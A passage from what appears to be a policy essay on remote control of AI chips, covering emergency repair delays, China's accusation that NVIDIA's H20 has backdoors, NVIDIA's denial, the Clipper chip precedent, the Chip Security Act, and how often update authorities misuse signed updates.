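The waiting period caused only part of that loss. Users had already claimed about 168,000 COMP when The Block published its report, so even a repair within a day or two would have come too late to save those. They claimed the other 195,000 or so, more than half of the 363,000 total, while the repair waited. An emergency power limited to stopping payments could have saved most of these without letting anyone add a rule. The delay did help in one way, by giving people time to notice that the hurried Proposal 63 would cause damage of its own.

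Exploitation of chip flaws would usually spread more slowly, because anyone on the internet could claim Compound's money, while a chip flaw helps only people who have the chips and know how to exploit it. In the earlier example of a policy engine with 1.5 exploitable flaws, waiting a week for each repair would add only about ten days of exposure over five years. But nine days can be enough for serious harm, since about 13,000 H100s, at the rate given earlier, could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in that time.

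### The dispute over AI chips

Governments and chipmakers are now arguing over whether anyone should have this kind of power over AI chips. On 31 July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator cited "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. In the quoted statement, the regulator did not name the experts or give technical evidence.

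NVIDIA replied the following week with a post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber, the company's chief security officer, wrote the post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). It also urged American policymakers to abandon proposals for tracking or disabling chips through their hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

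Reber's technical argument is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, and that one hard-wired into a chip is "a permanent flaw beyond user control". This is a fair objection to a simple remote switch. But Reber's post does not discuss designs like Petrie's, which tries to avoid a single point of failure by using thousands of separate blocks with several cryptographic designs. The objection to permanence also applies less to a policy engine, which the update authority can repair.

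Reber cites the Clipper chip as a precedent. The American government introduced it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while officials kept a copy of each chip's key. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the part of the chip that let officials find the right key and still use the encryption. That part relied on a checksum so short that a computer could try false values until one passed. The flaw let users escape the government's control, which is also the main worry about bugs in governance logic. It does not show that outsiders could have used the chip to spy on its users, though a thief who obtained the stored keys could have.

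Reber accepts optional tools and "timely patching" if the user knows and consents. That condition would rule out expiring firmware and forced updates, but it is compatible with the voluntary verification that Petrie and colleagues favour. NVIDIA itself has since moved away from consent. Within a year, it made the opt-in Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some foreign cloud providers. It did this through its terms of business rather than a signed update, so a provider still knows what it is running.

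The sponsors of the Chip Security Act have responded to the industry's objections by defending the bill and by amending it. When the act was introduced, Representative Foster argued that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in NVIDIA's products. The June 2026 amendment did more to address the companies' fears, since it does not direct officials to require a kill switch. But Foster also plans a separate bill on operating licences, which gives the companies a reason to doubt that this limit would last.

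Examining only what the chips do today cannot settle China's accusation or NVIDIA's denial. NVIDIA may be right that its current firmware contains no kill switch, but it could still sign a version that did. Owners would have to install that version, which gives them some protection as long as nothing forces them to. Chinese buyers therefore have to judge how NVIDIA will act in the future, and whether the American government will pressure it as it did Apple.

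### How much the cases prove

Sony and HP show that rightful holders of update authority do sometimes use a repair channel to impose a new rule, but they are the only clear examples here. NVIDIA weakened its own rule by mistake when it released a driver, and AMD, MSI and Clevo lost control of who could sign. In the San Bernardino case, Apple refused to use its power as the government wished. These cases are reasons to worry about the custody of keys and the quality of updates, but they do not show that update authorities tend to extend their own power.

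The cases also don't show how often misuse happens, because nobody has counted the ordinary updates. Journalists and courts noticed Sony and HP because something customers had paid for stopped working. The many updates that fixed a bug made no news, so a list of known cases makes misuse look more common than it is. But such a list undercounts hidden misuse, because an update that copied out data might never be discovered, whereas a printer's owner can easily see that it rejects a cartridge.

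Researchers could count how often signed updates contain hidden rule changes. In the earlier example, limiting emergency patches to provable bugs was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of abuse was above about 5%, or about 1.3% per update for an authority that signs four updates a year. If researchers properly examined about 235 randomly chosen signed updates and found no hidden rule changes, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below that. They would need access to the source code or a lot of reverse engineering, and the result would apply only to holders like those they had sampled. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI programme would have a stronger motive to hide rule changes than a printer company, and would probably be better at it.
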